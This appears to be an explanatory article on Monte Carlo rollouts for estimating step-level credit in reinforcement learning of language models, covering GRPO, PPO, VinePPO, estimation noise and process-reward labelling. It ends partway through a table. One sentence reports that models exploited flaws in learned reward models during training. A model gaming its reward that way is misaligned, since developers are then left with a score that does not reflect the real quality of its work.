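# Monte Carlo rollouts from intermediate states as step-level credit for language-model reasoning

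## Rewards for final answers and the problem of crediting single steps

Monte Carlo rollouts from intermediate states estimate how much a single step of a language model's reasoning adds to the chance of a correct final answer. The method takes a partly written solution, lets the model finish it several times, and counts how often the answer is right. Comparing the counts from before and after a step roughly measures the step's contribution. Most of the work concerns mathematics, where a short program can check a final answer but there is no comparably easy way to check the steps leading to it.

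### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training then updates the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

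In *DeepSeek-R1*, a well-known example, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model without rewarding the content of its reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 complete responses. One rule compared the final answer, given in a prescribed place such as a box, with the known answer. For programming problems, the grader ran the code against test cases. A second rule rewarded the correct layout. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use learned reward models, which are networks that judge a response, because it had seen models exploit their flaws during large-scale training.

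Grading of this kind is hard to game, but it provides little information. The model gets a sequence-level reward, which is one number for the whole response, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, Zhang (2026) puts responses at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. A correct response of that length may contain a false start and a lot of restatement along with one good idea, while an incorrect one may be sound until an error in the last line of arithmetic. In both cases, every line gets the same reward as the whole response.

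The credit assignment problem is working out which actions deserve the reward. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) cites Marvin Minsky (1961) for the term and addresses the problem with a value function, which estimates how good an action was without waiting for the delayed reward.

### Value and advantage for generated text

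The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a sequence of choices. Han and Hu (2026) apply it to text in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state, also called a "partial solution" or "prefix", is the prompt plus the response generated so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which chooses that token given the current state. The reward is zero for every action except the last, which ends the response and receives the grade R.

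The value of a partial solution s is the expected final reward if the policy carries on from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{the policy continues from } s].$$

With right-or-wrong grading, the value of a partial solution is the probability that the policy continuing from it reaches a correct answer. This value depends on the policy, so the same half-finished proof may have a value of 0.2 for a small model and 0.9 for a large one.

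The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it, written Q(s, a), minus the value of the state in which the policy took it. For a robot, Q is an awkward quantity, because the same motor command can land the machine in many different positions. Text has no such difficulty. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, the next state is simply the old string with the chosen token on the end, so all the randomness sits in the policy. Once the token is fixed, so is the next state s′. No reward arrives in between, so Q(s, a) equals V(s′), and

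$$A(s,a) = V(s') - V(s).$$

The same subtraction works for a longer unit, such as a line of working. Summing the token advantages within the line cancels the intermediate values and leaves the step advantage, which is the value after the line minus the value before it. The step advantages over a whole response sum to the final reward minus the value of the prompt.

An example will serve throughout. The problem asks how many positive divisors of 360 are multiples of 6. The model writes four steps:

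1. It restates the question.
2. It notices that every such divisor is 6 times a divisor of 60.
3. It factors 60 as 2² × 3 × 5.
4. It multiplies 3 × 2 × 2 and answers 12, which is correct.

Suppose the true values under the current policy are 0.4 at the prompt and then 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 after the four steps. The step advantages are 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.1. The restatement did not change the chance of success, while the observation about 60 turned a likely failure into a likely success. Factoring 60 added nothing because the model would have managed it anyway, and the last line removed the remaining 10% risk of a mistake.

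These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimated the advantages of individual steps on part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that most steps had little or no advantage.

### How GRPO and PPO assign credit

GRPO and PPO, the two methods that matter most here, are both policy-gradient methods. For each token, they compute the direction in parameter space that would make the token more likely, then multiply it by a weight. A positive weight raises the token's probability, and a negative weight lowers it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues list several weights that all give the correct update on average. The true advantage has almost the lowest variance, but it is unknown, so every practical method uses a substitute.

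GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the other responses to the same prompt. The policy writes G responses, and the grader scores each one. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's own reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

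Every token of response i then gets this same number as its weight, so no step gets a value of its own. The method does not need a second network.

Suppose the policy generates ten responses to the divisor problem and four are right. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The four-step solution's reward is 0.6 above the mean, so each of its tokens gets a weight of 0.6/0.49, or about 1.22. The table omits the division by the standard deviation to keep both kinds of credit in the same units.

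| Step | Value before | Value after | Step advantage | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the question | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2. Reduce to divisors of 60 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3. Factor 60 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4. Count and answer | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The step advantages share out 0.6 among the four steps, while GRPO credits the full 0.6 to each of them.

On average, GRPO gives a step the correct credit. Among all responses that open with this restatement, the four in ten that succeed give it a credit of 0.6, and the six in ten that fail give it −0.4. The average is zero, which is the restatement's step advantage.

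After step 3, 90% of responses succeed, so the step's average credit is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5, even though its advantage is zero. This credit comes from step 2, and any other line the model might have written in place of step 3 would have received it too. Because all the alternatives share the credit, it doesn't shift probability between them on average.

Han and Hu give the general result that, for samples from the current policy, subtracting a baseline from the reward yields an unbiased gradient if the baseline does not depend on the response. The group mean includes the response's own reward, but using it as the baseline only multiplies the estimate by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which this result does not cover. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces some statistical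 biases to that division.

The main problem with equal credit is noise. In any one batch, training strongly reinforces the restatement in the successful response even though it did not contribute to the success, and only further samples of the same situation will cancel the effect. Schulman and colleagues observe in their paper on advantage estimation that this variance grows with the length of the task, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of all the others. The case for step-level credit is therefore about efficiency, and it leaves open whether better credit is worth the work of obtaining it.

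Equal credit also has an exception when responses in one group begin with identical tokens. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) shows that if three of the ten responses share an opening, the update to that opening adds up their three credits, which is equivalent to crediting it with the average reward of the three responses. That average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the opening's value from three samples. The proof assumes a single update per batch and a loss that averages over tokens. Sullivan and Koller also found such overlaps to be common when training a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The openings must match token for token, and everything after the last shared token receives whole-response credit.

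PPO (proximal policy optimization) is meant to give each token its own weight. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to limit each update. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion, 20% in their best setting, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the objective. The weights normally come from a critic, a second network trained to predict the value of every partial solution. The final reward enters at the last token, and PPO spreads it backwards by combining the changes in the critic's predictions from one token to the next. A parameter λ controls how they are combined. At λ = 0, each token's weight is the next change in prediction, and at λ = 1 it is the final reward minus the prediction at that token. With a perfect critic and λ = 0, the token weights would add up to 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.1 for the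 four steps of the example.

Real critics are imperfect, and when λ is below 1 their errors bias the update. This bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train it to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

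### Returning to the middle of a solution

GRPO doesn't use step values, and PPO predicts them. A third option is to measure them by returning to a partial solution and trying again from there. In most of the settings where reinforcement learning was developed, returning to an earlier state is impossible or at least inconvenient. For example, a walking robot that has stumbled cannot go back to the moment before with every joint moving at its earlier speed.

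Restarting from an intermediate state is trivial with text because the state is a string. Anyone who has saved the prompt and the first two steps can feed them back to the model and sample a new ending. A continuation is one such ending, which is then graded; many papers call it a rollout. The average grade of K continuations from the same partial solution is an estimate of its value. In the example, continuations from the end of step 1 should succeed about 40% of the time and those from the end of step 2 about 90%.

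Zhang cautions that feeding the text back does not restore the exact internal state of the generating program, including its cached computations and random-number generator, which can add some noise to credit estimates. This looks minor for a self-contained mathematics problem. It is more serious for a model that has been editing files or browsing websites, since feeding back the text does not restore the files.

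The idea predates its use with language models. *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (Galperin, 1994) used rollouts to improve a program's judgement at the decision points it met during play. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025), a paper from the 1990s that went online in 2025, describes the procedure. The computer simulates the rest of the game many times after each possible move, with the existing program choosing all the later moves, and then plays the move with the best average result. This cut the error rates of the programs tested, in some cases by a factor of five or more. The programs ranged from random play to TD-Gammon, then an extremely strong neural network. AlphaGo later combined rollouts with a value network in its search for moves in Go. These programs used simulations mainly to choose the next move.

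The step from choosing moves to training a policy is clearest in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. The paper describes two ways of collecting data. The "single path" method runs the policy from start to finish and credits each action with the rewards that followed it. The "vine" method also runs full trajectories, but then returns to some of the states along them, tries several actions from each state and runs a short rollout after each action. All the rollouts from one state use the same sequence of random numbers to make the comparison between actions less noisy.

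The trade-off reported for the vine method has carried over to language models almost unchanged. For the same number of sampled action values, it gives much better estimates of advantage, but each estimate takes far more calls to the simulator. The method also requires a system that can be reset to an arbitrary state, which in practice meant a simulation.

Better estimates did not reliably produce better policies either. Both versions solved all the simulated locomotion tasks. On seven Atari games, the vine version scored much higher on two (7,732.5 against 1,973.5 on Q*bert, and 34.2 against 10.8 on Breakout), tied on Pong and scored lower on the other four. Each figure comes from a single run, and scores varied widely between runs, so these results are weak evidence about which version is better.

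Language models can easily be reset to an intermediate state, but running rollouts from it still takes a lot of compute. Some researchers use the resulting value estimates as step labels to train a process reward model, a network that then scores the steps of new solutions without further sampling. Others use the estimates to compute advantages during reinforcement learning. In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues subtract the estimate before a step from the estimate after it and use the difference to weight the step's tokens.

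## Estimating the value of a partial solution, and how wrong the estimate can be

The estimated value of a partial solution s is the average grade of K continuations from it:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k .$$

With right-or-wrong grading, each grade is 1 with probability V(s) and 0 otherwise, so the estimate equals V(s) on average for any K. A single estimate can still be far from V(s).

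### Sampling error

A grade that is 1 with probability V has a variance of V(1 − V), and averaging K independent grades divides that by K:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat V(s)] = \frac{V(s)\,(1-V(s))}{K}.$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error. It is largest at V = 0.5 and zero at V = 0 and V = 1, where every continuation ends the same way. A step advantage is the difference between two such estimates, and if they come from separate continuations, their variances add.

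| K | One value, V = 0.5 | Difference, both 0.5 | One value, V = 0.9 | Difference, both 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.300 | 0.424 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.150 | 0.212 |
| 9 | 0.167 | 0.236 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.177 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.030 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled K = 9 continuations per partial solution by default in VinePPO. When V is near 0.5, this gives a standard error of about 0.17 for one value and 0.24 for a step advantage, which is larger than the advantage of most steps. For an advantage of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero, its standard error must be 0.05. Solving 2 × 0.25/K = 0.05² gives K = 200 for each of the two partial solutions being compared. Halving the error by sampling alone always takes four times as many continuations.

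In the divisor problem, nine continuations per state would probably identify the step that matters, because its advantage of 0.5 is about 2.6 standard errors from zero. They are less reliable for the last step, which raises the value from 0.9 to 1.0. The program can grade the finished response directly, without continuations, but the estimate before the step still has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the advantage. About 39% of the time, all nine continuations from that earlier state succeed and the step gets no credit.

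Neighbouring steps also share a value estimate. If the continuations sampled after step 2 happen to do badly, step 2 looks worse than it is and step 3 looks better by the same amount. These errors cancel over the whole response, but they can produce a misleading dip and recovery in the middle. Kazemnejad and colleagues give an example where two routine lines of fraction arithmetic get advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. They treat these changes as real, though they say neither line is a meaningful error or insight. One unluckily low count of correct continuations after the first line would produce the same pattern.

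To check their estimates, they ran 256 continuations from each partial solution and used the average as the reference value, which has a standard error of up to 0.03. The error of the small-K estimates fell towards the end of a response, which they attributed to later steps being more predictable. The variance formula implies something similar, because the outcome becomes more settled as a response unfolds, and the average of V(1 − V) over responses cannot rise.

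They also report that 70–90% of the estimates during training were within 0.05 of the reference. With a standard error of 0.17, far fewer would be that close, so most of the accurate estimates must have come from partial solutions that were almost certain to succeed or fail. When the reference is 0.5, no estimate from nine continuations can be within 0.05 of it, because the estimates are all multiples of 1/9.

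The formula can also give too small an error when all or none of the rollouts succeed. If none of nine succeed, the estimated value and the estimated error are both 0, but a partial solution with a true value of 0.28 would produce the same count about 5% of the time.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, tried to carry this uncertainty into a process reward model. Such a model is usually trained to predict the observed fraction of successes. Theirs predicts a probability distribution over the true value and is trained to make the observed number of successes in 16 continuations likely. Using the model to choose the best of 16 responses to problems that include images raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over a standard process reward model, depending on the underlying network. They also changed the selection rule to penalize uncertain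 steps, so the gain isn't purely due to better handling of noisy counts.

### Why noisy credit can still train a policy

Nobody runs 200 continuations per step during training. The update can tolerate inaccurate individual advantages as long as their errors average out, and Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that they do for any number of continuations K ≥ 1.

Let s be the partial solution before a step, a the step, and s′ the partial solution after it. The true policy gradient adds up, over the steps of a response, the direction that makes each step more likely, weighted by its advantage:

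$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{steps}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(V(s')-V(s)\big)\Big].$$

Training replaces V(s′) − V(s) with the estimate V̂(s′) − V̂(s). Now hold the response fixed and average over the continuations only. If the program sampled them from the current policy, independently of the response, then V̂(s′) averages to V(s′) and V̂(s) averages to V(s). The direction ∇ log π(a | s) depends on the response alone, so it is a constant in this average:

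$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,(\hat V(s')-\hat V(s)) \,\big|\, \text{response}\big] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(V(s')-V(s)\big).$$

Averaging over responses then gives g. K does not appear in the result. It affects only the variance.

An error in the baseline V̂(s) does not change the policy gradient on average, provided that the error does not depend on which step the model took from s. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and the sum is still zero when every gradient is multiplied by the same baseline. Errors in V̂(s′) do not cancel in this way, so if V̂(s′) is too high on average after one kind of step, training will favour that kind of step.

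In the extreme case, K = 1, each estimated value is 0 or 1, so each intermediate step gets credit of −1, 0 or +1. In the divisor problem, the opening restatement would get +1 in 24% of cases, −1 in another 24% and 0 in the rest, which averages to its true advantage of zero. The step that reduces the problem to the divisors of 60 would get +1 in 54% of cases and −1 in 4%, which averages to 0.5.

Unbiased rollout credit can still be noisier than giving every step the whole-response reward. For the restatement, whose true advantage is zero, rollout credit has a variance of 0.48 with one continuation per state (K = 1), while whole-response credit, the final reward minus the prompt's value, has a variance of 0.24. The variances are equal at K = 2. For the factoring step, whose true advantage is also zero, rollout credit is already better at K = 1. Its mean square is 0.18, against 0.34 for whole-response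 credit, which still includes the contribution of the previous step. The benefit of rollouts therefore depends on where the step falls in the response as well as on K.

Each VinePPO iteration used 512 responses, each with several steps. The same partial solution rarely comes up twice, but similar steps change many of the same parameters, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel within an update and across updates. Training worked even with small K, though it worked better with larger K.

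Reducing the variance of reward differences can increase the variance of the gradient. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, examined groups of responses that share the same random disturbances, an approach related to the shared random numbers in TRPO's vine method. In one toy problem with a single decision, the grader rejected correct answers 10% of the time. Making it reject all or none of the correct answers in a group reduced the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the gradient, because the errors no longer cancelled within the group.

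### Practices that break the guarantee

The proof covers a plain policy-gradient update. VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO, including two practices that the proof does not cover.

The first is advantage normalisation, in which Kazemnejad and colleagues shift and scale the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The divisor, the batch's standard deviation, is computed from the same noisy estimates it divides, so the expected ratio is no longer proportional to the true advantage. In a large batch the divisor barely depends on any one estimate, so the effect is close to changing the learning rate. But sampling noise inflates the divisor, so a small K also shrinks the credit for real differences.

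GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each prompt's small group, which distorts more than a divisor shared across prompts. Sakib notes that the resulting estimate is biased because the divisor includes the reward of the response being scored. Dividing by group also changes how much each prompt counts. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), a lone correct response in a group of 16 gets a weight of 3.87, while a correct response in an evenly split group gets 1.

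The other practice is clipping, PPO's limit on how far a token's probability can usefully move, which VinePPO sets at 20% either way. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) observes that clipping has no effect while the old and new probabilities are identical, as they are for the first update on a batch. VinePPO goes over each batch of 512 responses twice in portions of 64, so most of its updates come after the policy has started to move. From then on, as Han and Hu explain, even the unclipped ratios of new to old token probabilities give the gradient of a substitute objective built around the old policy, and clipping adds bias to that gradient.

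This matters particularly for noisy credit. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified model in which rewards are pure noise, symmetric about zero. In this model, the unclipped part of the update has no average first-order effect on entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Under their conditions, however, the upper clipping limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it.

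A step with no true advantage gets credit that is roughly symmetric noise around zero, because the credit is the difference between two equally noisy estimates of the same value. Most VinePPO steps are close to this case, so clipping probably turns some of their sampling noise into a consistent bias in the policy updates. Park and colleagues did not test step-level credit, though, and their result doesn't show how large the effect would be.

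A subtler mistake is to reuse the response itself as one of the K continuations. Its ending is a valid sample of what happens after the step, so it can go into V̂(s′), but including it in V̂(s) introduces bias because that ending followed the step being evaluated. Part of the step's effect then enters the baseline, and the subtraction removes it. As with GRPO's group mean, the expected update shrinks. Here it is multiplied by (K − 1)/K, which is 8/9 at K = 9 and zero at K = 1. A higher learning rate compensates if K is the same everywhere, but if K varies between states, some steps lose more credit than others.

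### Selecting single steps

Averaging does not help a researcher judge whether one particular step was decisive. Suppose the researcher uses K = 9 and marks every step whose estimated advantage is at least 0.3 in either direction. About 24% of steps that start and end at a value of 0.5, and so have no effect, would be marked. A step with a true advantage of 0.1 that is marked as helpful must have an estimate of at least 0.33, more than three times its true advantage. Marking steps this way favors estimates that noise has exaggerated, so the errors among the marked steps no longer average to zero.

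Raising K to 64 would let fewer than one in a thousand no-effect steps pass the same threshold. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) used 64 continuations per token to search incorrect solutions for "critical tokens", points from which the continuations no longer reached the right answer.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, also used 64, to find single tokens after which the chance of success drops sharply. They criticise fixed cut-offs, such as a drop of 0.2 or 0.3, because the same apparent drop is stronger evidence at some values than at others. Their own rule marks a token as a cliff if

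$$\hat V_{\text{before}} - \hat V_{\text{after}} > 0.1 + 1.645 \times \text{standard error of the difference}.$$

With 64 continuations, this works out at a required drop of between about 0.18 and 0.24.

The rule allows for noise in one comparison, but a response contains hundreds of tokens. When a partial solution has a value of 0.5, a token with no effect has roughly a 0.3% chance of passing the rule, so 300 such tokens would produce nearly one false cliff on average. The actual rate should be lower, because many partial solutions have values near 0 or 1.

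Ko and colleagues rightly checked their selections with new continuations, since reusing the original counts would guarantee an apparent drop. They took incorrect responses and restarted the model either just before or just after the first cliff token. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on the first attempt 60% of the time from before the token and 23% from after it. The cliffs are therefore real as a group, even if some individual ones are not. The search took a lot of compute, at 4,047 GPU-hours for seven models and 230 problems.

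### What the value depends on

So far "the value" has meant the probability of success under the current policy. In practice the completer, the model that writes the continuations, can be a different model. Zhang stresses that changing the continuation policy, the length limit or the grader changes the quantity being estimated. Unlike sampling noise, this problem does not shrink with a larger K.

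Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show in *Rewarding Progress* how much the choice of completer matters. A completer's continuations can distinguish between steps only if it succeeds from some partial solutions and fails from others. A very strong completer can succeed from almost any partial solution, including one that contains a poor step, and a very weak one fails from almost all of them. In both cases the estimated value hardly changes from step to step, so the estimated advantages are close to zero and would remain so even with unlimited continuations.

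The estimate can also be too low or too high. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran eight continuations per step with four completers and compared the results with human judgements of where each solution first went wrong. The rollouts placed the first mistake too early when a completer failed from a sound partial solution, and too late when it repaired a mistake and reached the right answer. Early detections were concentrated on questions that the completer usually got wrong.

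One attempt to correct for the completer's strength divides the estimated value of a partial solution by the completer's success rate on the whole question and caps the result at 1. If a completer solves a question 40% of the time and succeeds from some partial solution 20% of the time, the corrected score is 0.5. This makes estimates from completers of different strengths more comparable, but it only rescales them and cannot recover the value under a model that nobody sampled.

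For reinforcement learning, the proof requires the continuations used to estimate V̂(s′) to come from the policy being trained. Using a smaller model or an old copy of the policy would generally bias the gradient. The baseline V̂(s) doesn't have this requirement, so a smaller, inaccurate model could in principle supply it, though a poor match would increase the variance.

Sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks tokens other than the most likely one, is also part of the policy. VinePPO sampled at 0.6 during training but at 0.35 during testing, so its training values are not quite the success rates measured in the tests. Ko and colleagues used each developer's recommended temperature, from 0.6 for the Llama models to 1.0 for Gemma. This is sensible for studying each model in normal use, but differences between model families may then partly reflect differences in temperature.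 At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so every continuation from a given state should be identical and sampling more than one is pointless.

When responses have a token limit, the value of a partial solution is the chance of reaching a correct answer before the tokens run out. VinePPO, for example, cut off responses at 1,024 tokens and graded whatever was there. A valid but long-winded step can therefore lower the value. Each continuation should get only the tokens that the original response had left. With a fresh allowance after every step, the model would have more room to finish than in a real attempt, and values late in a response would be too high.

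### Numerical noise from re-feeding text

Feeding a partial solution back in as text adds some variation even when the model, temperature and limits are fixed, because it does not exactly restore the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every token. The software normally rebuilds this cache in one pass. The result would be identical in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with how the software splits up the text and with the other requests in the batch. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch the model from one to the other, and the rest of the continuation then differs.

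In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and Matteson picked tokens where the model's first choice was less than about 2.7 times as likely as its second. The credit for such a token was the success rate of K continuations after it minus that of K continuations after the second choice. This compares two specific tokens, so it differs slightly from a step advantage, which compares a step with the policy's average behaviour.

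Each estimate was made in three passes with the same random seeds:

1. The model resumed from the cached state left by the original response.
2. The software ran the identical requests again, still using the cache. Any disagreement with the first pass is a floor, the amount of variation that exists without re-feeding.
3. Matteson cleared the cache and fed the text back in.

The main measure was how often an estimate changed sign relative to the first pass, counting positive, zero and negative as three signs. It excluded tokens whose estimate was zero in all three passes. The figures in brackets below count only changes between positive and negative. The last two columns concern selection, discussed below.

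| Run | Re-fed text disagrees | Repeat disagrees (floor) | Selection overlap, re-fed | Selection overlap, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4 (main run) | 33.8% (3.9%) | 15.1% (1.1%) | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 8 | 35.7% (4.9%) | 10.4% (1.0%) | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 16 | 36.8% (5.9%) | 23.0% (5.9%) | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0, K = 1 | 40.2% (0.5%) | 13.8% (0.0%) | 0.59 | 0.83 |
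| GRPO-trained 7B model, K = 4 | 35.4% (3.8%) | 9.1% (1.1%) | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 48.6% (6.2%) | 20.8% (3.0%) | 0.34 | 0.63 |

In the main run, re-feeding changed the sign 18.7 percentage points more often than a plain repeat did. Part of that gap comes from how the measure counts tokens, since re-feeding can create a non-zero estimate where the other passes had zero. Among tokens with a non-zero estimate in the first pass, the gap is 11.7 points, which is still substantial.

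Most of the changes were between zero and a small positive or negative number. With K = 4, an estimate can only move in steps of 0.25, so a single continuation that ends differently is often enough to cause such a change. The average shift was −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to 0.006), so there is no sign that re-feeding biases the estimates in either direction. An update that averages over many tokens should be largely unaffected.

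The selection of tokens is more fragile, as it was with ordinary sampling noise. Matteson selected tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 in either direction, imitating methods that look for critical tokens. The overlap columns give the number of tokens that both passes selected, divided by the number that either selected. In the main run, the overlap with the first pass was 0.68 after re-feeding and 0.84 after a repeat. It was much higher at K = 16, where the estimates move in finer steps.

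To confirm the cause, Matteson repeated part of the main run with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that always add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. All three passes then gave identical estimates at all 395 tokens tested. This is convincing evidence that rounding was responsible in that setting, and it rules out a fault elsewhere in the test program.

The passes shared their random seeds, so they would have been identical under exact arithmetic. Rounding changed some continuations, much as a partial change of seed would. A re-fed continuation is still a sample from almost exactly the same policy, so V(1 − V)/K should describe its error as well as before, and the disagreement rates are not extra error on top of that sampling error. Two estimates with different seeds would probably disagree more often than Matteson's did. Re-feeding should therefore do very little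 harm in a training run that draws new random numbers anyway. It is a real problem for a study that reports individual tokens as decisive and expects others to reproduce the list.

The experiment covers one set of easy problems, models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and one version of one inference engine. The rates apply to tokens where the model was nearly undecided, and would presumably be lower for tokens in general. Matteson did not repeat the re-fed pass, so it is unclear how much re-fed estimates vary from one pass to another. The test with batch-invariant kernels covered only ten problems. Some existing pipelines may avoid the issue without their users knowing, because an engine that still holds the original cache will reuse it when it receives the same text again.

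## Labelling steps for process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) learns from solutions in which every step has a label. Before labels came from rollouts, people had to judge the steps. The best-known human-labelled set is PRM800K, which covers GPT-4's solutions to competition problems.

### Math-Shepherd

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human judges with rollouts. Their procedure has five stages:

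1. Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, briefly trained on GSM8K and MATH, each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem. Without duplicates, this gave about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.
2. A simple rule, such as cutting at line breaks, split each solution into steps.
3. The completer, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model called LLemma, wrote K = 8 continuations from the end of each step.
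4. A program compared the final answer of each continuation with the known answer.
5. The eight grades became one label for the step.

This takes a lot of sampling. If a typical solution has six steps, the whole set needs about 21 million continuations.

The label y of a step can be hard or soft. With grades R₁ to R_K, the two definitions are

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \max_k R_k, \qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \hat V(s) .$$

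A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds. A soft label is the estimated value of the partial solution s that ends with the step. In the divisor problem, the soft labels of the four steps would be close to 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, while the hard labels would almost always all be 1.

The PRM reads the problem and the steps so far and gives step i a score r_i between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy between scores and labels over all T steps:

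$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big].$$

The baseline in the experiments was an outcome reward model, which gives the whole solution one score r. Its loss has the same form but only one term, and its label y is 1 if the final answer is correct.

The choice of label changes what a well-trained PRM predicts. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the average label of similar steps. That average is the value V for soft labels, and for hard labels it is the chance that at least one of K continuations succeeds, 1 − (1 − V)^K. At K = 8, a value of 0.3 already gives 0.94, so a PRM trained on hard labels gives nearly the same score to a partial solution that succeeds 30% of the time as to one that always succeeds. Wang and colleagues used hard labels because an ordinary language model can learn them as a choice between two special tokens.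 They saw no substantial difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels.

They first tested the PRM by using it to choose among 256 solutions to the same problem. A solution's score was the lowest score of any of its steps. On LLaMA2-70B's solutions to MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, majority voting on the final answer reached 39.4% accuracy, the outcome reward model 40.4% and the PRM 44.5%. Weighting the vote by the PRM's scores gave 45.2%. On GSM8K, the PRM's lead over the outcome reward model was smaller, 93.2% to 91.8%.

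The other test was reinforcement learning with PPO. The PRM gave a reward at the end of every step, while the outcome reward model gave one reward at the end of the response.

| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with the outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with the PRM | 84.1% | 33.0% |

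Training with the outcome reward model gave about 60% of the improvement on each benchmark, so the step scores account for roughly 2 points. That baseline's reward was a learned prediction of correctness rather than the exact answer check that later became standard, so the experiment can't show how much a PRM would add to that check. The PRM also went out of date as the policy improved. On MATH500, choosing solutions with the PRM was more accurate than majority voting before the policy was trained (37.3% against 35.1%) but less accurate afterwards (41.1% against 42.3%).

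Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a later model of the same size, surpasses these accuracies with a single attempt per problem, reaching 95.6% on GSM8K and 83.6% on MATH.

### How hard labels fail

A hard label depends only on whether the completer ever succeeds, so it can be wrong in either direction. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time from a sound step on a difficult problem, there is a 0.9⁸ = 0.43 probability that all eight continuations fail and the step gets the label "wrong".

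Suppose that step 3 of the divisor solution factors 60 as 2³ × 3 × 5, which is really 120. Most continuations would then reach the wrong answer, 16. If one in twenty corrects the error, the probability that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34. One such continuation is enough for the false factorisation to be labelled correct.

Sampling more continuations reduces one error and increases the other. The table gives the probability that a step gets the label "correct".

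| Completer's success rate after the step | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
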